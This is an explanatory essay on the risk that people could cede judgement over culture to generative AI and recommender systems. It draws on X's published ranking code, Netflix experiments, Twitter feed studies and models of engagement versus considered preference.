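# Automated creative work and algorithmic recommendation: how people could cede judgement over culture

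## What is handed over, and why it is counted among catastrophic risks

On the large music, video and social platforms, software picks much of what people hear, watch and read next. Other software now writes songs and stories, and draws pictures, from a short description. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence suggest that if both uses grow together, people could lose control over what their societies produce and enjoy, and eventually most of their influence over culture itself. Culture here means works such as songs, films, books and images, along with the tastes and standards by which people rate them. Most catastrophic risks involve a weapon, an accident or a machine out of control. This one is unusual because people take every step willingly, often with pleasure, and each step may be sensible on its own.

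### Making, choosing and judging

People take part in culture by making works, choosing among existing works, and judging whether the making or choosing went well. A person can hand over any of these and keep the others.

A songwriter might ask a music generator for a slow song, mostly piano, about a brother who has moved abroad. It returns four finished drafts with melody, words and a sung vocal. She discards three, rewrites a verse of the fourth, cuts its bridge because it sounds to her like the bridge from every other song of the kind, and releases the result. The generator does most of the making. She shares the choosing with it, since she picks one of the four drafts but has no say in which four she hears. She still does the judging herself, as when she decides that the bridge is too familiar to keep.

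A listener hears that song on the bus because his streaming app queued it after a track he had asked for. He has let the app choose, but he may still judge the song, as he does when he finds it weak and skips it. If it plays to the end while he reads his messages, he has formed no opinion of it, but the app still logs a completed play.

Judgement here means both the ability and the habit of deciding for oneself what is good, and of giving or finding reasons for it. A person can lose the habit while keeping the ability. The songwriter might still be able to recognise a stale bridge but stop checking for one, and for a while nobody else would notice.

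### What the software goes by

A recommender is software that selects and orders items for a user from a larger stock, using records of past behaviour. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes recommenders from search engines by their ability to work without a request, which helps when people do not know what they could ask for. Generative AI covers models that produce text, images, music or video from a prompt. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) groups both as systems that suggest items or content to suit people's preferences or requests. The difference between them matters for culture because a recommender can only promote songs that already exist, while a generative model can produce new ones.

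A platform can record its users' engagement, such as plays, clicks, likes and time spent, but it has no direct record of what they think is good. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour that arises in the normal use of a platform and that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or another party. The correlation is loose. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a person may answer a post because it made them angry, click on an item to find out what it is, or watch something addictive out of temptation. They add that a deliberate "like" is stronger evidence than a click that someone values an item.

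A considered preference, by contrast, is what a person would endorse wanting after reflection. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, give its conditions as adequate information, a richer set of options, and enough self-control. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), a paper on aligning recommenders with human values, names "informed and deliberative preferences" as something future systems might optimise.

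The argument relies heavily on the concept of considered preference, but nobody can observe the choice a person would have made under better conditions. A critic who claims to know what listeners would want on reflection may therefore only be stating the critic's own taste. Lazar and colleagues point out that many users deplore the heated moral tone of online debate and engage with outrage anyway. This is good evidence that what people say conflicts with what they do. It does not show which of the two reflects their considered preference, although researchers can at least ask them.

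### Delegation that a person can take back

To delegate is to let a system make or choose something on one's behalf, and people did it long before computers. Pedreschi and colleagues note that librarians and friends have always influenced what others read and listen to. A listener who cooks dinner to a queue of unfamiliar songs has decided where his attention goes, and he may find music he would not have found alone. A songwriter who plays no instrument can hear her idea performed. In *AI4People*, an ethical framework from a committee of twelve experts, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) argue that people can give agency to machines without losing their own, and may end up able to do more.

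Refusing to delegate has drawbacks too. Some social networks show posts in chronological order instead of ranking them. Lazar and colleagues object that this leaves each user to do all the sorting, which can become unmanageable as the network grows.

Floridi and colleagues argue that delegation is compatible with autonomy if people keep the power to take decisions back. In their "decide-to-delegate" model, people choose which decisions to make themselves, delegate others when there is good reason to, and can always decide again, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. Their wording requires only that people can override the delegation in principle. That standard is too low for culture, since a streaming app meets it by having a stop button. Under a stricter test, delegation is revocable if the person can still notice a bad result and can still take the task back. A pilot who has forgotten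 how to land fails this test, even though he can still switch off the autopilot. People cede judgement when they delegate a task and no longer check the result, or no longer could.

It can be hard to notice a loss of control. Stray and colleagues separate having control from feeling in control, and cite research in which settings that did nothing made users more satisfied, while users of working settings could miss even large effects. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which deals with long chains of AI agents acting for people, describes a different failure, in which overseers who receive too many requests for approval may start to grant them without checking, and then hold authority in name only. The paper isn't about art, but a songwriter reviewing her fortieth AI draft of the evening is in much the same position.

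In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults with some experience of AI how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), creative work averaged 1.93, close to "a moderate amount". Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, and of the nine areas only mental health and emotional support scored lower than creative work, at 1.51. Privacy does not seem to explain creative work's lower score, since respondents worried less about their data in creative tasks than in almost any other area. The respondents leaned towards AI, with 62 per cent holding a positive view of it, and they were rating described scenarios, which may differ from what they do in practice.

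Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour bounded autonomy, with AI doing much of the work and a person keeping some involvement, oversight or final authority. Their evidence that people want the final say is weaker than one might expect. They asked everyone who wanted at least a little AI help to describe how it should work, and 8.8 per cent of the usable answers across all nine areas explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision for the human. The other respondents may have taken for granted that a human would do this.

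### Five claims in a chain

The argument that delegation of this kind could end in catastrophe needs all of the following:

1. People delegate the choosing and the making of cultural works to software.
2. The software selects by a criterion other than people's considered judgement.
3. What people produce, and what they like, moves towards that criterion.
4. People lose the skill, the habit or the alternatives they would need to correct the movement.
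5. They cannot recover the influence they have lost.

Suppose the songwriter learns that the app more often queues songs with a chorus in the first ten seconds, and starts asking her generator for those. The listener hears so many that he comes to expect them. After some years, she cannot write a bridge without help, and he cannot name anything he would rather hear. The teachers, small labels and radio hosts who might have shown them something else have gone out of business, and nobody can rebuild the skills those people had.

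Parts of this story can be observed today. People clearly delegate, and there is good evidence that the criterion recommenders use differs from considered judgement. Stray and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, Google and Spotify, report that most recommenders optimise some form of engagement at their core, alongside many other signals. A music generator's criterion is harder to state because it lies in the examples and ratings that shaped the model.

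Experiments are needed to establish whether output and tastes then follow, and the evidence on this is less firm. Lazar and colleagues severely criticise present recommenders, yet they describe the rigorous evidence that recommenders help cause the problems of online debate as mixed. One difficulty, Pedreschi and colleagues observe, is that researchers typically know what users chose but not what the recommender had shown them beforehand, which makes it hard to tell the recommender's influence from tastes users already had.

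Evidence on lost skill is newer still and comes mostly from outside culture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early findings from medicine and office-type tasks that people who rely on AI can lose some unaided ability or fail to catch its errors. It lists the lack of long-term evidence among the main obstacles to knowing more. Nobody has observed a permanent loss, so permanence remains a forecast, and no short experiment could establish it.

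One of these claims can also be true without the others. A listener might lose the habit of choosing, and with it some of his judgement, even if his app served him a selection varied enough to keep his taste broad. The largest step is from one person's loss of judgement to a whole society's. Critics, teachers and friends can make up for it when a single listener forgets how to look for music. For a whole society to lose its judgement, those people would also have to disappear or come to depend on the same systems.

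### Why a slow loss can count as a catastrophe

The five claims could all hold without anyone dying or even being unhappy. Some researchers still speak of catastrophe because of how they define it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes existential risks as catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, which would include a permanent dystopia as well as extinction. It lists dependence on AI systems, often discussed as enfeeblement, among the possible results of a competitive race to automate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the same standard to a gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden AI takeover, and counts that loss as an existential catastrophe if it is permanent.

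So the classification depends on the claim about recovery. Without it, the rest of the chain describes a cultural decline, perhaps a serious one, that a later generation could reverse. Two other assessments classify related risks in ways that do not assume a permanent loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats threats to autonomy as a systemic risk, alongside effects on the labour market. It defines autonomy as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them, where those values are not the product of manipulation or deception. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) groups cultural and individual flourishing with autonomy and child safety.

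Many who accept the argument's early claims do not accept its conclusion. Lazar and colleagues hold that recommenders weaken people's deliberate control over their attention without abolishing it, and they propose replacements that would work from goals a user states in ordinary language. Pedreschi and colleagues think that the mutual influence between users and algorithms might make social problems worse or better, and they call for legal and political intervention. These remedies make sense only if the damage is repairable. A sceptic about permanence can add that tastes have swung back before, that users can leave a platform, and that legislatures can regulate the ones they stay on. Those who take the forecast seriously answer that every such correction depends on somebody noticing that something has gone wrong, and on other ways of making and choosing culture having survived for people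 to go back to.

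## How a recommender decides what people see

The second claim in the chain, that software selects by something other than considered judgement, is the easiest to check because one large platform, X (formerly Twitter), has published code. X released large parts of its recommender in 2023, updated them in September 2025 and published a rewritten version in January 2026. The code shows the kinds of decision a recommender involves and who makes them, although a feed of short posts differs from a film or music service, and most platforms disclose far less.

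### From a log of behaviour to a set of predictions

When a user opens the For You feed, X shows her a mix of posts from accounts she follows and posts from strangers. According to the notes X (2026) published with its code, the system first fetches her recent engagement, such as likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts she follows. Smaller acts can count too. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that one of the two ranking models in the September 2025 release treats taking a screenshot as a positive signal.

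Examining every post on the platform closely for every user would be too slow, so a faster search first retrieves candidates. X gathers recent posts from the accounts the user follows and uses two neural networks to find posts by strangers. One network turns her history into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each post. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a measure of similarity, and the most similar posts become candidates. Bekavac and Mayer report that the retrieval stage in the 2025 release collects about 1,700 posts. Filters then remove duplicates, posts she has already seen, posts containing words she has muted, and anything more than 48 hours old. A post that fails at this stage cannot reach her, even if it would have scored well.

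For each post that remains, a ranking model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions. X lists fifteen, including liking a post, replying to it, lingering over it, muting its author and reporting it. These are all things a user does on the platform, and the list does not include what the user later thinks of the post.

### The score

The system now has fifteen probabilities for each post and needs one number to sort by. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

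score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is the predicted probability of an action and w is the weight the platform gives that action. Actions such as blocking an author have negative weights, so a post that will probably annoy the user ranks lower.

A music app could use the same formula to choose between two songs, giving a finished play a weight of 1 and a like a weight of 2. If Song A has a 0.6 chance of being finished and a 0.05 chance of a like, it scores 0.6 + 0.10 = 0.70. If Song B has chances of 0.4 and 0.08, it scores 0.40 + 0.16 = 0.56, so the app plays A. The app could also predict the chance that the listener would later call the song worthwhile, and add that to the score with a weight of 1.

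| | Chance of finishing | Chance of a like | Score on these two | Chance of "worthwhile" | Score on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song A | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| Song B | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.26 |

B now scores higher, although the songs, the listener and the first two predictions have not changed. Any weight above 0.35 on the third prediction would have put B first. Without that prediction, B would score higher only if the app weighted a like more than 6.6 times as heavily as a finished play.

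The platform can check a prediction against what the user does, but it has no such check for a weight. For this reason, Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, call the predictions a forecasting task and the weighting a judgement by the platform. They report that a reply earned 13.5 points in the 2023 formula, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, so a 1 per cent chance of a reply was worth as much as a 27 per cent chance of a like. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* says such changes are common. It also welcomed the 2023 formula's high weight on negative feedback, because it lets users improve their feeds by marking what they do not want.

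Adding the terms together is also a choice. Li and Gao point out that it lets a post make up for a lack of expected replies with many expected likes. They simulated X's ranker using posts about the 2024 US election, and tried to reduce the exposure of unreliable sources relative to reliable ones. Changing the weights did little or made the problem worse. Holding back posts that seemed unlikely to draw replies or quotations worked better. Li and Gao count every reply, including angry ones, as a sign of thought.

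### Arranging the page and learning from it

Recommenders often adjust and arrange items after scoring them. X's ranking model scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so it cannot account for similarities among the top ten. Later rules add variety, for example by lowering the scores of further posts by the same author. Other adjustments favour some kinds of post over others. With the default settings in the 2025 code, a post by someone the user does not follow keeps 75 per cent of its score, and so does a reply. Both reductions apply to a reply by someone the user does not follow, which keeps about 56 per cent. The system then inserts advertisements and other material. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a further layer at Netflix, where one algorithm selects and orders the rows on the home page and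 others order the titles within each row.

The platform logs whatever the user does next, and later versions of the model learn from it. Pedreschi and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which users' choices train a recommender that then influences their next choices. Outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their models. The log contains no record of how a listener would have responded to a song the app never played.

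### Why behaviour is a poor record of what people want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a mathematical model of people whose preferences conflict, using an example like this one. A guest at a party empties the bowl of crisps beside him, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps, or he may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. If it had been a bowl of salad, the host could have refilled it without much thought.

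The model splits a user into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item in front of it, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. After each item there is a probability p that the impulsive self wants another, in which case the user carries on regardless. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. There is also a probability q, after each item, that the reflective self still has an interest in more; once that interest ends, further items are worth nothing to it. Let v be the average value of an item while the interest lasts, and W the value of spending the same time elsewhere. Then, for anyone who chooses to visit at all:

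expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit that the reflective self wants. The second term covers the overrun, which lengthens the visit and leaves the user worse off.

If W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, with no impulsive pull (p = 0), a visit lasts five items on average and brings a net benefit of 2.5. Suppose the platform then changes its selection of content and visits lengthen to six items. If the new content holds the user's reflective interest for longer (q rises to 5/6), the benefit rises to 3. If it is only harder to put down (p rises to 0.5), the benefit falls to 1.5. Visits are the same length in both cases, so a platform that measures only length cannot tell which change it has caused.

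It may well keep going in the same direction. As p approaches 0.71, visits lengthen to seven and a half items and the benefit shrinks towards zero. Beyond that point the reflective self expects a loss and stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". The platform would be baffled, because its figures had improved right up to the day the user left.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform in their model aims only to make its users better off, but goes wrong by inferring what they want from their behaviour. Replacing a greedy owner with a benevolent one would therefore not solve the problem, though a greedy owner could make it worse. They also don't treat all gripping content as harmful. In another of their examples, more gripping content is also better content, so engagement and benefit to users rise together up to a point and then diverge.

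One can object to the assumption that people's reflective preferences represent everything they want. Someone who stays up late reading a comic novel may be glad she did, even if she had planned otherwise. The model also treats tastes as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that a recommender changes what people want. The first assumption doesn't have to hold fully, though. As long as people would rather have avoided some of what they consume, longer visits can mean either more benefit or less.

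Background listening, like that of the man on the bus, makes the listening record even harder to interpret. Porcaro and Monaldi (2025) interviewed 21 Italian listeners for *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* and found that they tended to use streaming platforms out of routine, with little critical understanding of how the recommendations work. The sample is small, and Porcaro and Monaldi call their findings exploratory. Still, a listener who does not know that finishing a song counts in its favour has no reason to skip a song he merely tolerates.

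### Checking the ranking against users' own ratings

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 study of how Twitter users rated the tweets its ranking chose for them. The researchers recruited 806 users in the United States, who each installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown, and hid them from the user while it did so. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that the user followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed together in random order, saying how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

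When asked whether they wanted more tweets like the ones they saw, people scored those chosen by the engagement-based ranking slightly higher than those shown in chronological order, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers spread). For political tweets, chronological order scored higher by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets chosen by the engagement-based ranking were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets, and more hostile to the other political side.

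The first of these results is evidence against the view that engagement ranking serves people worse than no ranking at all. But the improvement was slight for a system with years of data about each user, given that a chronological list makes no attempt to find good tweets. The political result is harder to defend. The ranking chose political tweets that users wanted less than those in the chronological feed, even though Twitter's internal experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed.

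The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the study captured each feed at only one moment. Participants also gave quick verdicts, which are closer to considered preferences than clicks are but still fall short of reflection. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by these verdicts, anger declined, but so did the number of tweets from the reader's political opponents. Whether that would be an improvement is discussed under remedies.

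Later evidence suggests that the emphasis on hostile material was not limited to one month. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a test on X in 2024 with 1,120 artificial accounts. The For You feed amplified toxic posts by 39.2 per cent and polarising posts by 32.3 per cent compared with the chronological Following feed. Because artificial accounts have no preferences, the test could not measure whether anyone wanted those posts.

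### Can retention stand in for satisfaction?

Platforms can reply that they value a click or a finished play only as an early sign that someone will be satisfied and come back, and that they set the weights to serve that longer-term goal. Milli and colleagues accept that platforms run experiments to find the rankings that best retain users. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix during their project, similarly treat a rise in total viewing as the key test of whether new recommendations serve people better, because people would not play a title unless they preferred it to doing something else. They add that their measures are not the core ones that Netflix optimises.

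The reply is partly right. Someone deciding on Tuesday whether to open an app is free of the pull that kept her there on Monday night. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self makes that decision, so retention has a real advantage over visit length as a measure of benefit to the user. But retention shows only whether a visit is worth more than nothing to her. In the example above, the user returns when her benefit is 2.5, and she still returns when p has risen to 0.7 and her benefit has fallen to 0.17. Real users differ, so a decline of that size would drive some of them away. The platform would notice that, but it would not learn how much worse visits had become for those who stayed.

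Milli and colleagues tested a prediction that follows from the platforms' reply. They reasoned that if companies select rankings that bring people back, the tweets Twitter chose should leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. Readers did report more happiness, by 0.12 standard deviations, but they also reported more sadness and anxiety, and anger rose most, by 0.27. This was the only one of the study's five main hypotheses that failed. Kleinberg and colleagues point to other experiments, in which researchers induced people to stay off social media. Those people seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people's return to a platform proves that it serves them well.

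Measuring retention is probably a good way to catch a ranking that drives people away, but it is a much weaker way to tell what they value from what they put up with. A platform that tunes its weights to maximise retention still makes a judgement about value, once, when it chooses retention as the goal.

### Language models enter the ranker

Since 2025 X has been building language models into this machinery, and it has done so in two ways that are easy to confuse.

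One approach is to have a model label the posts. In the September 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found code that attaches thirteen annotations from Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. They include marks for spam, violence and low quality, and a score for "slop". The feature is off by default in the published code, and outsiders cannot see whether it is on in the live system. The code doesn't define low quality or slop. Grok assesses both, and the rest of the system receives only the result. Unlike a count of likes, these assessments would rate the merit of what people write, by standards that neither writers nor readers can look up. An auditor who ran Grok again on the same post might get a different answer.

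The second is to rebuild the ranker. For its 2026 version, X adapted the design of Grok-1, an earlier model in the series, to learn from records of engagement. The company says that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb, and that the model now estimates relevance from what each user has liked, replied to and shared. Musk has called the result "purely AI", Social Media Today reports. But the model still outputs probabilities for the same kinds of action, and a weighted sum still turns them into a score. A more powerful model may predict clicks more accurately, but that doesn't make a click a better sign of what someone values.

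Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors on the earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025 that the company was also working on merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads, as Bekavac and Mayer record.

A language model could also let people say what they want instead of leaving the system to infer it. Lazar and colleagues' proposal for recommenders that work from goals in ordinary language depends on this. X already uses the topics a person follows and drops posts containing words they have muted, but a written request could do far more. A listener might ask for songs in languages he does not speak, with nothing he has heard this year. The app could use that request to search for candidates, to filter them or to add a term to the score. It would still have years of his plays and skips, many of which would conflict with the request.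 The platform would decide how much the request should count against that history, unless the app let the listener set this himself.

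## How far recommendation steers and narrows what people consume

A platform's ranking score affects culture only to the extent that people watch and listen to what it puts first. One worry is that software is making too many of people's choices, and another is that those choices are growing narrower. Netflix staff have published detailed evidence on both.

### How much of the choosing the software does

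The best-known figure comes from *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), in which Gomez-Uribe and Hunt of Netflix wrote that their recommender "influences choice for about 80% of hours streamed" (quoted in Filmmaker Magazine). Search accounted for the rest. In 2026, Aridor and colleagues wrote that the recommender drives about 80 per cent of the 97 billion hours that people watched in the first half of that year. The hours come from Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), but the percentage still comes from the 2015 paper, and Netflix has changed its algorithms a great deal since then. Multiplying the two gives about 78 billion hours, but nobody has measured that total.

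The percentage also measures where viewing starts, which is different from what causes it. Suppose a woman is already waiting for the new season of a detective series. The software predicts she will want it and puts it at the top of her home page, where she clicks on it. Her click counts as a view from a recommendation, although she would otherwise have searched for the title.

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of Netflix recommending a title from how well the title fits a subscriber's past viewing. In their model, a title's appeal is the sum of these two parts and chance. They estimated the size of each part from five weeks of viewing in early 2025 by about two million US subscribers, who could choose among some 7,000 titles. They could distinguish the effect of recommendation from fit because Netflix varies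 some of its recommendations at random to learn from the results. They checked the model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix showed more of some kinds of title and less of others. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

They then simulated how a different recommender would change engagement, meaning the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day. Engagement would fall by 4 per cent with matrix factorisation, Netflix's approach about ten years earlier, which describes each user and each title by a short list of numbers learned from past viewing. It would fall by 12 per cent if everyone saw the same list of the most popular titles, and by 16 per cent if Netflix picked titles at random.

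So 84 per cent of engagement would remain even if recommendations were random. This is consistent with a recommender being behind 80 per cent of viewing, because someone who watches a poor thriller after the good one has vanished from her home page still counts as engaged. The simulation estimates the recommender's effect on whether people watch, but not on what they watch. Zielnicki and colleagues think the losses would grow as subscribers came to trust a worse recommender less. But they did not tune their version of matrix factorisation, so the 4 per cent may overstate the current system's advantage.

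They also compared the chance that a subscriber watches a title Netflix recommends to her with the chance that an average subscriber watches it without a recommendation. For a typical recommended title, the recommendation causes about half of the difference. The effect it would have on anybody accounts for 6.8 per cent of the gap, and another 41.9 per cent arises because the people the software picks respond more strongly than others would. The remaining 51.3 per cent arises because the software picks people who were already more likely to watch.

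Recommendations still strongly influence whether people watch individual titles. By the same Netflix estimates, a recommendation roughly triples the chance that an average subscriber watches a given title. Five of the six people who produced those estimates were employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) also reports, from a field experiment on the film site MovieLens, that recommendations raised consumption by more than exposure alone could explain.

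### Measuring variety

A recommender could steer people towards a wider range of works or a narrower one, and the answer depends on whose range one measures. Individual diversity is how varied one person's consumption is. Collective diversity is how much the consumption of different people differs. Researchers usually approach collective diversity through the spread of everyone's plays across titles, often with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, one squares each title's share of the total and adds up the results:

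H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three songs have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of plays, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If the shares shift to 40, 35 and 25 per cent, it falls to 0.345. A lower figure means less concentration. The index also equals the chance that two plays picked at random are of the same song.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) illustrates how the variety each person consumes can rise while the variety across all users falls. In its example, four users each consume a different item, A, B, C or D, until a recommender leads all of them to consume both A and B. The table also includes a case in which every user consumes all four items.

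| What four listeners play | Index for each listener | Index for all plays together | Songs any two listeners share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One song each: A, B, C or D | 1 | 0.25 | None |
| A and B equally, all four listeners | 0.5 | 0.5 | All |
| A, B, C and D equally, all four listeners | 0.25 | 0.25 | All |

When everyone moves from one song to A and B, each listener hears more variety, but total plays become more concentrated. If everyone instead plays all four songs, total plays are as varied as they were at the start, even though all listeners now play the same songs. A low concentration index for total plays is therefore weak evidence that people differ from one another, so some researchers also measure the overlap between pairs of users.

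### Popularity bias

Recommenders tend to suggest popular titles more often than people's tastes would justify, which is called popularity bias. This happens because popular titles generate far more of the records that a recommender learns from. The software has plenty of evidence about who enjoys a film that ten million people have watched but very little about one that three hundred have, so the well-known hit is the safer guess.

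Aridor and colleagues describe it with a model of three titles: a hit, a moderately popular title and a niche one. Each user has one favourite among them. The software either identifies that favourite or falls back on the hit. Suppose the hit is the favourite of 50 per cent of users, the middle title of 35 per cent and the niche title of 15 per cent. Suppose also that the software recognises 60 per cent of the middle title's fans and 20 per cent of the niche title's. The share of users who get the hit is then

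0.50 + (0.35 × 0.4) + (0.15 × 0.8) = 0.76

Half of users like the hit best, but the software recommends it to three quarters of all users. If engineers improve the software so that it recognises 80 per cent of the middle title's fans, the hit's share of recommendations falls to 69 per cent and the middle title's rises from 21 to 28 per cent. The same improvement for the niche title, from 20 to 40 per cent of its fans, would shift only 3 per cent of all recommendations, because so few people like it best. Better software should therefore spread recommendations more widely, and moderately popular titles should gain most.

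Popularity bias can also reinforce itself, because plays of a recommended hit count as further evidence for recommending it. Dunivin and Smaldino (2025), in *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity*, compare this to ants that follow the strongest scent trail and strengthen it as they walk, until the whole colony uses one path. They write about search engines for scientific papers, and fear that well-known work crowds out better or newer ideas. But they also see a benefit in concentration, because researchers who have read the same papers can work together more easily. A series that everyone in an office has seen could have a similar benefit.

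### What the earlier studies found

Researchers studied this kind of feedback before personalised feeds became common. In the 2006 Music Lab experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up an artificial market for songs. Aridor and colleagues cite it as evidence that showing people what others choose can make the biggest hits bigger. Music Lab did not tailor songs to each listener, so it was more like a pop chart than a modern home page. Aridor and colleagues also cite a 2011 field experiment by Tucker and Zhang, in which popularity information favoured hits where people's tastes were alike but could help niche products where tastes varied.

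Fleder and Hosanagar modelled recommenders in 2009 and found that popularity bias could concentrate total sales. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) traces to that work the idea of a "diversity paradox", in which each person explores more while overall demand concentrates on fewer items. In 2018 Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated a recommender that learned from choices it had already influenced, and found that the simulated users became more alike and benefited less from what they consumed.

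Field experiments gave mixed results. Lee and Hosanagar tested recommendations on a retail site and found that purchases became more varied for individuals but more concentrated overall. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes the opposite pattern in Spotify's test of personalised podcast recommendations on about 900,000 premium users in seventeen countries. Users listened to more podcasts, and each person's listening became less varied while listening overall became more varied. A second Spotify study from 2020, by Anderson and colleagues, also linked recommendations to narrower individual listening over time. At Wayfair, a furniture retailer, 95 per cent of customers saw personalised recommendations and 5 per cent saw popular items. Total searches and sales were more varied with personalisation.

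Some of these findings may have been right about the software of the time. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that if Netflix returned to matrix factorisation, an older form of personalisation, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of viewing, a measure of concentration, would rise by 37.5 per cent. Showing everyone the same popular titles would raise it by 42.5 per cent, so matrix factorisation, at least without tuning, would concentrate viewing almost as much as a single list of hits. Random recommendations would lower the index by only 2.5 per cent, so the current system concentrates viewing only slightly more than chance would.

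### The Netflix holdback test

The strongest evidence on current software comes from an experiment that Aridor and colleagues analysed. It covered 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days, from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start. The other received each improvement as Netflix released it, as most subscribers did. Companies call this a holdback test and use it to measure the combined effect of all the changes.

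During those weeks Netflix's engineers changed the design and training of the ranking model, adjusted how much different user actions counted in training, built specialised rankers for parts of the interface, and updated the data the models used. They made none of these changes to promote or demote titles because of their popularity, so any shift between hits and other titles was a side effect of trying to predict people's choices better.

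Aridor and colleagues ranked titles by how often subscribers played them, and called the top 5 per cent superstars, the bottom half the long tail, and the rest the middle tail. With the newer software, recommendations shifted from superstars to the middle tail, and their concentration on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell by 5.7 per cent. Plays shifted the same way, but their concentration fell by only 1.2 per cent, which in the three-song example would take the index from 0.38 to about 0.375. Plays probably shifted less because subscribers can still search for a hit or continue a series they have begun.

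The long tail hardly changed. An improvement of this kind might help a band with a modest following, but not a songwriter with a few hundred plays. Aridor and colleagues point to signs that producers have already responded to such a shift, for example in a study of how digitisation helped sustain medium-budget films.

Viewing hours also rose by 0.37 per cent, plays by 0.62 per cent and the number of different titles per subscriber by 1.2 per cent. Since every episode counts as a play, this suggests that subscribers tried a few more titles as well as watching more of what they knew.

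It is less certain whether subscribers liked the extra titles. They watched 1.3 per cent more titles for at least half an hour and gave 0.57 per cent more thumbs up, but both measures fell slightly as a share of the titles they started. Aridor and colleagues suggest that subscribers had started some marginal titles they would otherwise have skipped, but could not establish whether the newly played titles suited viewers better or worse than the ones they replaced.

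Outsiders cannot repeat this test by Netflix staff, and its conclusion is convenient for the company. But Netflix assigned a very large number of subscribers to the two groups, and the effects were stable or growing over the 60 days, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The more important limit is that both groups had one of the most developed recommenders in the world, so the test did not compare having a recommender with having none. Aridor and colleagues expect the same result on other platforms only where hits already reach their audience and moderately popular titles generate enough data for the software to learn from. Many smaller services would not meet those conditions.

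### Simulating a longer period

Sixty days may be too short for popularity to reinforce itself much, so researchers use simulations to study longer periods. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, took the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers and simulated two further years of shopping. For each purchase, a customer had a fixed probability of choosing from a recommender's list of twenty items. Otherwise the customer chose from a mixture of popular items, past purchases and unfamiliar items. The recommender learned from the new purchases every simulated month.

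The study measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item has an equal share and approaches 1 when one item has nearly everything. As reliance on recommendations rose from none to total, the average customer's coefficient fell by 11 to 35 per cent, so individual purchases became more even. But total purchases across all customers became more concentrated with most of the recommenders tested.

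The choice of algorithm made a large difference. LightGCN, which recommended only the twenty most popular items, more than doubled the average overlap between customers' purchases. NeuMF, the most accurate at predicting purchases, reduced the overlap by up to a third and barely changed total concentration. This fits the Netflix result, but accuracy can't be the whole explanation. In Barlacchi and colleagues' 2026 simulations, ItemKNN, a simple method with poor accuracy on the Amazon data, led to more purchases of less popular items than a more accurate method did.

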